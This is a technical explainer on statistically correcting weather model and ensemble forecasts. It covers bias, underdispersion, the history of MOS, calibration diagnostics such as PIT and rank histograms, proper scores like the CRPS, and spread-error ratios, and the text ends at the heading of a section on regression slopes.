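# Using weather model output as predictors in statistical postprocessing, from single forecasts to ensembles

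## Weather models, ensembles and why their output is corrected

Statistical postprocessing corrects weather forecasts by regression. A forecaster fits a statistical relation between a weather model's past output and the observations that followed, then applies it to each new forecast. The result is usually a probability distribution for the temperature, wind speed or rainfall at one place and time. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, count such methods among the key components of forecasting at many national weather services. According to Glahn (2020), in *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, the word "postprocessing" came into wide use only around 2000, about three decades after the first operational systems.

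### What a weather model computes

Numerical weather prediction (NWP) begins with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis, which meteorologists build from balloon soundings, satellite measurements, and aircraft and surface reports. A computer stores this state as values of wind, temperature, pressure and humidity on a three-dimensional grid. The model uses the equations of fluid motion and thermodynamics to calculate how fast each value is changing, moves all the values forward by a few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast time. Many processes, such as the formation of a single cumulus cloud, are smaller than a grid cell. The model estimates their average effect from the grid values using approximate formulas called parameterisations.

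One such run is a deterministic forecast, which gives one value for each variable, place and time. The lead time is the time from the start of the run to the time being forecast. For example, a forecast for noon on Wednesday from a run that starts at 00:00 on Monday has a lead time of 60 hours.

A weather model's grid value is an average over a grid box and a span of time, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading global models, advises users not to treat the value at the nearest grid point as a forecast for a town. The forecast can differ from a thermometer reading for two reasons. First, the forecast average can differ from the true average over the box, because the model has persistent faults or gets the timing or strength of a weather system wrong. Second, the true average can differ from the reading at the station, because the station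 sits higher than the rest of the box or faces south, and because weather varies within the box from hour to hour. Observations of the box average are rarely available, so forecasters usually see only the combined difference. A regression fitted to station readings corrects the systematic part of that difference without having to separate the causes.

Height is the most familiar of these causes. A model's mountains are smoother than real ones, and ECMWF adjusts the temperature at the nearest grid point for altitude, using a standard rate of cooling with height. At the usual 6.5 °C per kilometre, a mismatch of 300 metres changes the temperature by about 2 °C, but the actual rate on a given day may be quite different. On a coast, the nearest grid point may be in the sea. The model also does not predict the temperature at 2 metres directly, so ECMWF interpolates it from the lowest model level,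 about 10 metres up.

### Ensembles and their members

A deterministic run carries no information about its own uncertainty. A forecaster could attach the average error of past runs to it, but the error to expect changes with the weather. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, gives the reason in two lines of mathematics. Write the model as dX/dt = G(X), where X is the state of the atmosphere. A small error δX in the starting state then grows according to

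d(δX)/dt = (dG/dX) δX.

Because G is nonlinear, its derivative dG/dX depends on X, so the same small error can stay small from one starting state and grow rapidly from another. Palmer's example of rapid growth is the October 1987 storm over southern England, which forecasters missed at very short range. A finer grid does not remove this sensitivity and may increase it, because the model then resolves the instability better.

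To create an ensemble, a forecasting centre draws a sample of plausible starting states and runs the model forward from each. Each run is called a member, and the scatter of the members at a given lead time estimates the uncertainty on that day. Leutbecher and Palmer call such sampling the only feasible way to follow how a probability distribution of atmospheric states evolves. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, the centre's current ensemble has 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control run, uses a grid of about 9 kilometres, and runs out to 15 days twice a day.

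Centres make members differ in three main ways, and they often combine them:

- **Different starting states.** ECMWF adds small perturbations to the analysis. Buizza, in *The ECMWF initial ensemble perturbation strategy*, describes two ingredients: singular vectors, which are the perturbations that grow fastest over a set interval, and differences between several parallel analyses, each made with randomly disturbed observations and a randomly disturbed model.
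- **Different physics.** Random changes to the parameterised processes give each member a slightly different model. Other ensembles assign each member its own fixed set of parameterisations.
- **Different models.** A forecaster can also pool runs from several weather services.

How an ensemble is built determines whether its members can be told apart, and therefore how a regression can use them. When the members come from random perturbations, their numbering is arbitrary, so today's member 7 has no more in common with yesterday's member 7 than with yesterday's member 31. Statisticians call such members exchangeable, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) treats the 50 perturbed ECMWF members this way. Exchangeable members usually enter a regression through their mean and spread, since a separate coefficient for each would be meaningless.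 Separate coefficients can make sense when an ensemble combines one run from each of three weather services, because each member then always comes from the same model, which has its own systematic errors.

Real ensembles often mix distinguishable and exchangeable members. Gneiting (2014), in *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*, treated the ECMWF output of the time as 52 forecasts in three groups: a high-resolution run on a 16-kilometre grid, the control on a 32-kilometre grid, and 50 exchangeable members on that coarser grid. Older papers use this layout, but it no longer exists. According to ECMWF's *Description of the upgrade*, ECMWF dropped the old control with the model upgrade of May 2026 and gave its name to the data stream that had carried the high-resolution run. The ensemble now has one control and 50 perturbed members on the same grid. The control is still statistically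 distinguishable because, averaged over many forecasts, it is more skilful than any perturbed member.

Exchangeability can also be approximate. The first ensemble at the Met Office, the British weather service, consisted of seven runs started 12 hours apart. The earliest run should have been the least skilful, but Palmer recalls that over a month the difference was too small to worry about.

### Bias and underdispersion

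Model output shows two faults often enough to have shaped the whole subject.

Bias is an error that persists on average. Suppose a model forecasts 3.0, 5.5, 1.0 and 4.0 °C for a valley station on four winter mornings, and the thermometer reads 1.2, 3.3, −1.1 and 2.1 °C. The errors are 1.8, 2.2, 2.1 and 1.9 °C, so the forecasts have a warm bias of 2.0 °C. Subtracting 2 °C from the next forecast would remove nearly all of the error. Real biases vary with season, hour and place. For example, ECMWF maps the biases of its daily minimum and maximum temperatures separately. Its maps for summer 2017 leave out stations where the model's ground height was off by more than 100 metres, to separate the model's own errors from those caused by the terrain.

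Underdispersion means that an ensemble's spread is too small for the errors that occur. Suppose that five members forecast 14.6, 14.9, 15.0, 15.2 and 15.3 °C for tomorrow afternoon. Their mean is 15.0 °C and their standard deviation is about 0.27 °C, which suggests that the forecast is accurate to within about half a degree. Suppose also that on a hundred past days with an equally tight ensemble, the observation typically lay 1.5 °C from the mean, above it about as often as below. There is no bias to subtract, but on most days the error is much larger than the spread implies.

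The problem has several causes. Palmer traces it to experiments in which Tony Hollingsworth, then at ECMWF, added random noise to the starting state and expected it to grow, but the model's own smoothing damped it. Wilks and Hamill, in a 2007 comparison of correction methods, list imperfect ways of generating the starting states, imperfect parameterisations and the deterministic form of the model equations. Forecasting centres have fixed some of these faults in the ensembles themselves. In its early years the ECMWF ensemble had too little spread over the northern hemisphere in summer, because the fastest-growing perturbations were concentrated in the southern hemisphere, where it was winter. Buizza reports that ECMWF then computed the perturbations separately for each region, and that the random physics it introduced in 1998 made the ensemble substantially more reliable, especially in the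 tropics.

Part of this error would remain even with a perfect model, because the average over a grid box varies less than the weather at a point inside it. An ensemble with exactly the right spread for the average is therefore too narrow for a rain gauge. The spread can also be too large, and the 2026 upgrade included a change to reduce it for wind at 10 metres. Estimating the spread from data is safer than assuming that it needs widening.

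### The general remedy and its notation

Both faults have the same remedy. The forecaster gathers past pairs of forecast and observation at one lead time, chooses a family of distributions and a rule that links its parameters to the forecasts, and picks the coefficients that best fit the past observations. Each new forecast then goes into the rule, and a full distribution comes out. The symbols are these:

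| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | the observation, unknown when the forecast is made |
| x | the forecast of y from a single run |
| x₁, …, xₘ | the forecasts of y from the m members of an ensemble |
| x̄ | the ensemble mean, (x₁ + … + xₘ)/m |
| S² | the ensemble variance, Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(m − 1) |
| F | the predictive distribution; F(z) is the probability, given the forecasts, that y is at most z |

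Postprocessing estimates the distribution of y given x, or given x₁, …, xₘ. For an ensemble, Gneiting gives the example of a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of x̄ and whose variance is a linear function of S². A deterministic forecast (m = 1) has no S², so the width of the distribution has to be estimated from past errors alone. In both cases the distribution should be as narrow as possible while remaining calibrated, which means roughly that observations behave like draws from it.

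In this scheme, x has to carry information about y but does not have to be an accurate forecast of it. A model that always runs exactly 2 degrees too warm is as useful, once corrected, as the same model without the offset. However, the relation between x and y must hold in the future as it did in the training data. Every upgrade of the weather model puts this at risk, because the training data then contain the errors of the old version.

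Reforecasts are the usual solution to this problem. A reforecast is a forecast for a past date made with the current model, so its errors are the ones that need correcting. ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate* describes the system as of 2024, in which ECMWF ran the model from nine start dates spread over the five weeks around the present calendar date, for each of the last 20 years. That gives 180 training pairs for each station and lead time, although starts a few days apart are not fully independent. Each reforecast had 11 members, compared with 51 in the live ensemble. This difference is one reason to divide by m − 1 in S², which makes the expected value of S² the same for small and large ensembles when the members are exchangeable. Reforecasts take computing time, and not every centre produces them.

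### From perfect prognosis to operational ensembles

Forecasters used regression before they had usable computer forecasts to use as input. In 1948 William Klein of the US Weather Bureau related five-day winter precipitation in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the upper-air circulation for the same five days. Glahn reports that on new data, with observed maps as input, the equations gave the right precipitation class about two-thirds of the time and did better than the official forecaster. With forecast maps, they were right about a quarter of the time and did worse than the official forecaster.

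Klein concluded that the method had to wait for better maps, and championed it for two decades. It became known as perfect prognosis, or perfect prog. According to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Perfect prognostic*, the developer fits the relation on observed variables, or representations of them such as analyses, at nearly the same time as y. To make a forecast, the forecaster replaces those variables with model output, treating it as if it were perfect. The method needs no archive of forecasts, and the equation doesn't have to be refitted for a new weather model. But because the regression is fitted without forecasts, it can't correct the model's errors. At the valley station above, a perfect-prog equation would leave the 2-degree warm bias in the forecast.

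Glahn, who worked at the same bureau, disagreed with Klein and concluded that the equation should be fitted using the forecasts themselves as predictors, at the same lead time as in later use. This method, called model output statistics (MOS), regresses observations on the output of a weather model. Because x in the training data contains the model's errors, the fitted coefficients correct for systematic errors and give less weight to x where it is unreliable.

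MOS needs a long run of forecasts from one stable model, which was hard to get in the mid-1960s because the operational models were changing fast and nobody was archiving their forecasts for this purpose. Glahn and Dale Lowry therefore adapted a small model of their own for the eastern United States, in part to build such a history. The first MOS product, surface wind forecasts at 105 stations, came from this model around 10 June 1968. The equation for each wind component had three terms, a constant and the two components of the wind implied by the model's pressure field. Glahn and Lowry had only a few months of data, so they had to pool all the stations into one fit. Perfect-prog temperature forecasts for 131 cities followed that September, and for a time the two methods ran side by side. Glahn and Lowry described MOS in a 1972 paper that became the standard reference. Perfect prog has since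 largely faded from day-to-day forecasting.

Ensembles came later and from a different group of people. The Met Office's seven-run system began making monthly forecasts in November 1985, and Palmer believes it was the first real-time probabilistic ensemble based on atmospheric models. Many at ECMWF resisted using ensembles for forecasts up to about ten days ahead because they preferred to use the computing time for a better single run. ECMWF nevertheless began running its ensemble operationally on 23 November 1992, with 33 members, and had expanded it to 51 by the end of 1998.

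Weather services were slow to adopt statistical correction of ensembles. Gneiting reviewed the latest reports, dated 2009 to 2012, from 20 countries that used ECMWF forecasts. Most corrected only the bias of the single high-resolution run, and just three (Austria, France and Hungary) listed any calibration of the ensemble. This left forecasts considerably less accurate than they could have been. In ECMWF work cited by Gneiting, regression on the ensemble improved surface temperature forecasts by the equivalent of two to four days of lead time, with larger gains where the raw forecasts were poor, as in mountains and along coasts.

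AI weather models, which are neural networks trained on past weather, now supply the same kind of output. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running a 51-member AI ensemble operationally alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). The AI ensemble's members differ because of random noise fed into the network. A regression can use their values as x₁, …, xₘ in the same way, with coefficients fitted to the AI model's own errors.

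## What calibration means for a probabilistic forecast, and how to check it

A forecaster can learn very little about the quality of a probabilistic forecast from a single case. If the forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a normal distribution with mean 8 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the observed temperature is 10 °C, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. To judge forecast quality, the forecaster needs many pairs of predictive distributions and observations, preferably ones not used to fit the regression.

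*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) set out the framework that later work on postprocessing has largely adopted. Calibration is statistical consistency between the predictive distributions and the observations that follow. If a forecasting system is calibrated, the observations look like random draws from its distributions, so events with a forecast probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. The aim is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

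Sharpness and calibration are each easy to achieve alone. Shrinking a forecast's standard deviation makes it sharper, but the observations will then fall outside the stated intervals too often. A climatological forecast, which gives the long-run distribution of temperature for the time of year every day, is calibrated. Its probabilities are correct, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to grit the roads tonight.

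### The probability integral transform

The most common check computes the probability integral transform (PIT) for each case. The PIT is F(y), the value of the predictive distribution function F at the observation y. In the example above, the reading of 10 °C is one standard deviation above the mean, so F(10) = 0.84, which means the forecast probability of a temperature at or below 10 °C was 84%.

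If F is continuous and y really is a draw from F, then F(y) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For any p in that range,

P(F(y) ≤ p) = P(y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p.

A histogram of the PIT values from many forecasts should therefore be flat. Gneiting and colleagues find that 10 or 20 bins are generally enough.

The PIT needs a small adjustment for rainfall, because rainfall's distribution has a lump of probability at exactly zero. Suppose the forecast gives a 60% chance of a dry day and the day is dry. F jumps from 0 to 0.6 at zero rainfall, and the forecaster draws the PIT value at random from that range. In general, the PIT value is F(y−) + U[F(y) − F(y−)], where F(y−) is the forecast probability of a value strictly below y and U is a random number between 0 and 1.

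### Ranks and coverage

An ensemble has no smooth F, so the check uses the observation's rank among the m members, which is 1 if it lies below all of them and m + 1 if it lies above all of them. If the observation is exchangeable with the members, every rank has probability 1/(m + 1). The histogram of ranks over many forecasts, called the rank histogram or Talagrand diagram, should then be flat too. The check works the same way however the members were produced. *GenCast* (2023), for example, uses it as one test of an AI ensemble built on a diffusion model.

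Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a stated interval. The central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile of F to the 95% quantile, and should contain the observation nine times out of ten. For an ensemble, the natural interval is the range from the lowest member to the highest. The observation falls outside it only at rank 1 or rank m + 1, so the nominal coverage of the range is

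1 − 2/(m + 1) = (m − 1)/(m + 1).

The range of a perfectly calibrated ensemble contains the observation 66.7% of the time with five members and 96.1% of the time with fifty. Even with fifty members, the observation will therefore fall outside the range on about one day in 25.

The same arithmetic allows a fair comparison between an ensemble and a fitted distribution F. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues treat the quantiles of F at levels 1/(m + 1), 2/(m + 1), …, m/(m + 1) as m ensemble members, so both forecasts have rank histograms with the same number of bins. Another option is to fit a normal distribution to each raw ensemble and compute PIT values for both forecasts.

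### What the common faults look like

In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen illustrate the standard faults with observations drawn from N(0, 1) and forecasts that are wrong in known ways. The table gives their settings for bias, underdispersion and overdispersion, with percentages calculated from the normal distribution.

| Forecast | Fault | PIT histogram | y below 5% quantile | y in 50% interval | y in 90% interval | y above 95% quantile |
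|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | none | flat | 5% | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| N(0.5, 1) | bias (too high) | slopes down to the right | 13% | 45% | 86% | 2% |
| N(0, 0.75²) | underdispersion | U-shaped | 11% | 39% | 78% | 11% |
| N(0, 2²) | overdispersion | hump-shaped | under 0.1% | 82% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Rank histograms take the same shapes. If the forecasts are too low, the slope reverses. MetEd, a training site for forecasters, describes an ensemble with a low bias as having too few observations in the low ranks and too many in the high ones. Bias and underdispersion both reduce coverage below the nominal level, so coverage alone can't distinguish them. Checking the two tails separately can, because bias puts too many observations in one tail, while underdispersion puts too many in both.

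Real histograms are never perfectly flat, even when the forecasts are calibrated. With 1,000 independent forecasts and 20 bins, each bin should hold about 50 cases with a standard deviation of about 7, so counts of 40 or 60 can easily arise by chance. Weather data are rarely independent, because nearby stations and successive days tend to have similar weather. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, points out that the usual tests of flatness assume independent ranks, and develops tests that allow for correlation in time. Without such a test, an analyst who pools hundreds of stations can easily find a "significant" departure from flatness that was caused by one unusual week.

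Observation errors also affect the histogram. If a thermometer adds random error to the truth, its readings scatter more than the ensemble members do, so even a perfect ensemble gets a U-shaped histogram. One remedy is to add noise of the same size to each member before ranking. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues tried this on an ensemble for the Pacific Northwest, and the noise barely changed the histograms. Observation errors should matter most at short lead times, when the ensemble spread is small.

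### Why a flat histogram is not enough

Gneiting and colleagues showed the weakness of the PIT histogram with a simulation. On each of 10,000 simulated days, a number μ is drawn from N(0, 1), which stands for everything a forecaster could know about the weather that day. The observation is then a draw from N(μ, 1). Four forecasters compete:

- The **ideal** forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1).
- The **climatological** forecaster ignores μ and issues N(0, 2) every day. This is the long-run distribution of the observations, since their variance is 1 + 1.
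- The **unfocused** forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where a coin toss sets τ to +1 or −1.
- **Hamill's** forecaster hands each day's task to one of three students at random. One student issues N(μ + ½, 1), another N(μ − ½, 1) and another N(μ, 1.69).

All four PIT histograms come out essentially flat, and the coverage is close to nominal for everyone. Only the widths of the intervals differ.

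| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean width of 50% interval | Mean width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 |

Hamill's forecaster is never right, because every student is wrong every day. The PIT histogram slopes down for the student who forecasts too high and up for the one who forecasts too low, so the two combine into a shallow U. The third student's distributions are too wide, which produces a hump that nearly cancels the U. The cumulative distribution of the pooled PIT values differs from the uniform one by at most 0.0032, which is too small a difference to detect in 10,000 cases.

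The same thing can happen at a real station, with seasons in place of students. If the forecasts run too warm in spring and too cold in autumn by half a standard deviation, and their spread is too large in summer, the histogram for the three seasons together can look flat although every season needs correcting. Without summer, about 7% of the observations fall below the 5% quantile and about 7% above the 95% quantile, so the histogram is U-shaped. An analyst who reads this as underdispersion will widen the distributions, when the right correction is to remove a bias that changes with the season. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned against both taking a flat histogram as proof of calibration and assuming that a U-shape means underdispersion. Biases at different stations cancel in the same way.

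The remedy is to draw a separate histogram for each season, station and lead time. Splitting the cases by the forecast also helps, for example into days with a cold, average or warm ensemble mean. The cases should not be split by the observation. On the hottest days of the summer, even the ideal forecaster's PIT values will be high, because the analyst picked the days when y came out high.

### Probabilistic, marginal and conditional calibration

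A flat PIT histogram is evidence of probabilistic calibration, which is one of several senses of the word.

Marginal calibration compares the forecast climate with the actual climate. For every threshold z, the average of F(z) over all forecasts should equal the fraction of observations at or below z. The difference between the two, usually plotted against z, should stay near zero. In the simulation, it does for the ideal and climatological forecasters but not for the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's, whose average distributions are too spread out. This check detects two of the three forecasters that the PIT histogram missed.

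But marginal calibration alone is a very weak requirement. Gneiting and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who issues N(−μ, 1), predicting warmth when cold is coming and vice versa. Over the long run these forecasts have the right climate, so they are marginally calibrated, but they fail the PIT check badly.

Conditional calibration asks whether the forecast can be taken at face value on the occasions when the forecaster issues it. The strongest version that uses only forecasts and observations is auto-calibration:

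P(y ≤ z | F) = F(z) for every z.

A forecast is auto-calibrated if, among all the days with the same predictive distribution F, the observations follow F. Auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, proved that a forecast can have both of these properties without being auto-calibrated, using an example with three possible outcomes and three equally common types of day.

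| Type of day | Forecast probabilities (low, middle, high) | True probabilities (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Averaged over the types, the forecast and true probabilities of each outcome are both one third, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. The PIT values are also exactly uniform. But on type A days, the forecast gives the middle outcome a 25% chance, and it happens only 10% of the time.

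Auto-calibration is very hard to check in practice for a quantity like temperature, because a forecaster rarely issues exactly the same distribution twice. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) describe a general trade-off between how strong a notion of calibration is and how easily it can be checked. They recommend combining different kinds of checks.

One compromise is to reduce each distribution to the probability of a single event, such as frost. The forecasts are calibrated for frost if it occurs on about 20% of the days with a forecast probability of 20%, and likewise at the other probabilities. A plot of observed frequency against forecast probability, called a reliability diagram, should then follow the diagonal. Probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent for a yes-or-no event, which removes the difficulty for that event only. A forecaster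 interested in both frost and heat needs a separate diagram for each.

The fraction of raw ensemble members that predict an event is not an auto-calibrated probability, even if the members are random draws from the true distribution. With five members, all five will sometimes be above freezing on a night with a real chance of frost, so the ensemble gives frost a probability of zero. A small ensemble can therefore look overconfident in a reliability diagram even if nothing is wrong with the weather model. Fitting a smooth distribution to the members reduces this effect.

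The climatological forecaster passes even the strict test, because it issues N(0, 2) every day and the observations over all days have exactly that distribution. So calibration in the strongest of these senses doesn't make a forecast informative, and one has to check sharpness as well. But greater sharpness doesn't guarantee a better forecast when the PIT is the only check on calibration. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that are probabilistically calibrated yet have a smaller average variance than the true distributions.

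### Proper scores

To rank competing methods, it helps to have one number that covers both calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule S(F, y) gives a penalty for issuing F when y occurs. It is proper if, whenever y has distribution G,

E[S(G, y)] ≤ E[S(F, y)] for every F,

and strictly proper if equality holds only for F = G. Under a proper rule, forecasters who believe G can't improve their expected score by issuing anything else.

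The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where the integral runs over all thresholds z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold, the integrand is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. This is the Brier score, the standard score for yes-or-no events, and the CRPS adds it up over all thresholds. An equivalent form is

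CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. For a point forecast the second term is zero and the first is the absolute error. The CRPS also has the same unit as y, so one can compare the mean CRPS of a set of distributions directly with the mean absolute error of a deterministic run.

For a normal distribution the integral has a closed form. With u = (y − μ)/σ,

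CRPS(N(μ, σ²), y) = σ { u [2Φ(u) − 1] + 2φ(u) − 1/√π },

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, also called the ignorance score. It is −log f(y), where f is the predictive density. For a normal distribution this is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

Take an observation of y = 10 and three forecasts centred on 8:

| Forecast | u | F(10) | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
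|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(8, 2²) | 1 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 2.11 |
| N(8, 0.5²) | 4 | 0.99997 | 1.72 | 8.23 |
| The single value 8 | – | – | 2.00 | not defined |

The first CRPS is 2 × (0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564) = 1.20. All three forecasts miss by 2 degrees, and the penalty grows with the confidence of the forecast. If the thermometer had read 8.2, the narrow distribution would have scored best at 0.15, followed by the single value at 0.20 and the wide distribution at 0.48. Averaging the CRPS over many days shows whether the extra confidence was justified.

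For large errors, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error and the logarithmic score in proportion to its square. A few large errors can therefore dominate a mean logarithmic score, which is why Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues prefer the CRPS. Either score can also be minimised to fit the regression.

An ensemble has a CRPS too. The forecaster replaces the expectations by averages over the members:

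CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

(A "fair" variant adjusts the second term for small m.) If the observation is 16.5 °C, the earlier ensemble of 14.6, 14.9, 15.0, 15.2 and 15.3 °C has a CRPS of 1.50 − 0.14 = 1.36, barely better than the 1.50 for issuing the mean alone. A normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the typical size of past errors, scores 0.90.

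The four simulated forecasters have almost indistinguishable PIT histograms, but both scores clearly separate them. The mean CRPS is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused and 0.78 for the climatological. The logarithmic scores, in the same order, are 1.41, 1.52, 1.53 and 1.75. Forecasters often express such results as a skill score relative to a reference, which for the CRPS is 1 minus the forecast's mean score divided by the reference's. Against climatology, the ideal forecaster has a skill of 1 − 0.56/0.78, or about 0.28. This is the highest skill possible in that simulation, because the rest of the variation is unpredictable. Since the highest possible skill depends on how predictable the weather is, skill scores from places with different weather are hard to compare.

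Proper scores can still rank forecasts incorrectly when the sample is small. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen drew observations from a normal distribution and scored several fitted forecasts, some with the wrong shape. With 1,000 cases, a lognormal forecast had a better CRPS than the normal one, while the logarithmic score ranked them correctly. With a million cases, the normal forecast also had the better CRPS. They recommend using more than one score and giving confidence intervals, for instance from bootstrap resampling.

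They also warn against scoring only the extreme cases. In their test, computing the CRPS only for observations above a high threshold made a forecast with an obviously wrong, heavy-tailed distribution look best. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts a heatwave every day will score well if only heatwave days are counted. The proper way to emphasise extremes is to keep every case and put a weight w(z) inside the CRPS integral, so that high thresholds count for more.

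### Spread and error

For ensembles there is one more common check, which compares the ensemble variance with the squared error of the ensemble mean. Suppose that on a given day the members and the observation are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The expected value of S² is σ². The expected squared error of x̄ is slightly larger, σ² + σ²/m, because the mean of m members has sampling error of its own. The spread-error ratio allows for this:

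R = √{ [(m + 1)/m] × mean of S² / mean of (x̄ − y)² }.

A reliable ensemble has R close to 1. Values below 1 suggest too little spread, and values above 1 too much. The variances and squared errors must be averaged before taking the square root. The correction for ensemble size hardly matters with 50 members, but without it a perfect five-member ensemble would have a ratio of 0.91. In the five-member example, S² is 0.075, and if the root-mean-square error is 1.5 °C, then R = √(1.2 × 0.075/2.25) = 0.20.

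Some analysts apply the correction to the error instead. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) subtracts the mean of S²/m from the mean squared error. The two versions agree for a reliable ensemble but not otherwise (the example would give 0.18), so it helps to state which one is used.

Bias and observation error both inflate the measured error and make an ensemble look underdispersed. The analyst should remove the bias first. If the variance of the observation error is known, the analyst can subtract it from the mean squared error. However, according to *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024), estimating the bias from a finite record systematically changes the measured ratio between spread and error.

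The average ratio can be 1 even if the spread varies incorrectly from day to day. To check the daily variation, an analyst can group the forecasts by S² and plot each group's mean squared error, corrected for ensemble size, against its mean S². Ideally the slope is 1. But S² from a finite ensemble is a noisy estimate, so the group with the highest values includes many days whose S² is high by chance, which makes the slope too low. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) demonstrates this on ECMWF's sub-seasonal forecasts. The slope deviated from 1 even in perfect-model experiments, which have no true forecast error. A shallow slope from a small ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the spread carries no information.

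Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, who work at Canada's environment ministry, raise a more basic objection. Write μₓ and σₓ² for the mean and variance of one member over many days, and μᵧ and σᵧ² for those of the truth. They show that the expected difference between the corrected spread and the squared error is

−(μₓ − μᵧ)² + (σₓ² − σᵧ²) − 2[Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Cov(xᵢ, y)].

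All three terms are zero for a reliable ensemble, but they can also cancel in an unreliable one. In one of their simulations, the members have variance 4 and the truth has variance 1, a difference of 3. The covariance is 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the truth, a difference of 1.5, so the sum is 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0. The spread equals the error and the rank histogram is flat, but when the ensemble mean is far from normal, the truth tends to lie among the least extreme members. Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in the operational Canadian ensemble's five-day forecasts of summer temperature about a kilometre above the southeastern United States. With the bias removed, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble still forecast unusually warm days too often.

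The practical danger is applying the wrong correction. In another of their cases, the members depart twice as far from the long-run mean as the truth does, and each member has a correlation of 0.9 with both the truth and the other members. The average S² is 0.4 and the mean squared error is about 1.0, so the ensemble looks underdispersed. Adding random noise to the members would raise the average S² to 1.0 and flatten the histogram. The right correction is to halve every member's departure from the long-run mean, which reduces both the average S² and the mean squared error to about 0.1. A regression of y on x̄ makes this correction without a separate diagnosis, with a slope of about one half and a residual variance of about 0.1. This is a good reason to correct the centre of the distribution before drawing conclusions about its width.

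### An order of checks

Gneiting and colleagues applied most of these tools to two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington. They compared three methods: persistence (the latest reading plus a sample of recent errors), an autoregressive time-series model, and a regime-switching model that also used readings from two other sites. The inputs were wind measurements rather than weather model output, but the same checks apply, and the results show why no single check is enough.

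1. **Set aside test cases.** Use forecasts that played no part in the fit, and treat each lead time separately. At Stateline there were 5,136 hourly cases from May to November 2003.
2. **Look for bias.** Compute the mean error by season, hour and station, and correct it before judging the spread.
3. **Draw PIT or rank histograms and compute coverage.** Start with all the cases together, then split them by season, station and forecast value. At Stateline the histograms were flat for persistence and the regime-switching model. The autoregressive model had a hump, and its 50% intervals contained 55.6% of the observations.
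4. **Check marginal calibration, and draw reliability diagrams for the thresholds that matter to users.** The autoregressive model gave some probability to a wind speed of zero, although hourly averages below 1 metre per second almost never occurred.
5. **For a raw ensemble, compute the spread-error ratio.** Use the correction for ensemble size, and compare the long-run variance of the members with that of the observations, so that cancelling errors come to light.
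6. **Measure sharpness.** Report the average width of the intervals, and a box plot if the widths vary a lot. The 90% intervals averaged 5.31 metres per second for the regime-switching model, 6.55 for the autoregressive model and 7.51 for persistence.
7. **Compare mean scores on identical cases, with some measure of uncertainty.** The mean CRPS was 0.97 metres per second for the regime-switching model, 1.12 for the autoregressive model and 1.20 for persistence. The regime-switching model beat the autoregressive one in all seven months, which would happen with probability 1/128 if the two were equally good. Persistence came last in spite of its flat histogram, because its intervals were so wide.

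## Using a single forecast as a predictor

The simplest way to correct a single run is to subtract the average of its past errors, as at the valley station with its warm bias of 2 °C. Every forecast then changes by the same amount. Model output statistics (MOS) lets the size of the correction depend on the forecast itself. With one predictor, the equation is

y = a + bx + ε,

where a and b are constants and ε is an error that averages zero. A forecaster usually estimates a and b separately for each station and lead time. Subtracting the mean bias amounts to assuming that b = 1.

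### Why the slope is often below one

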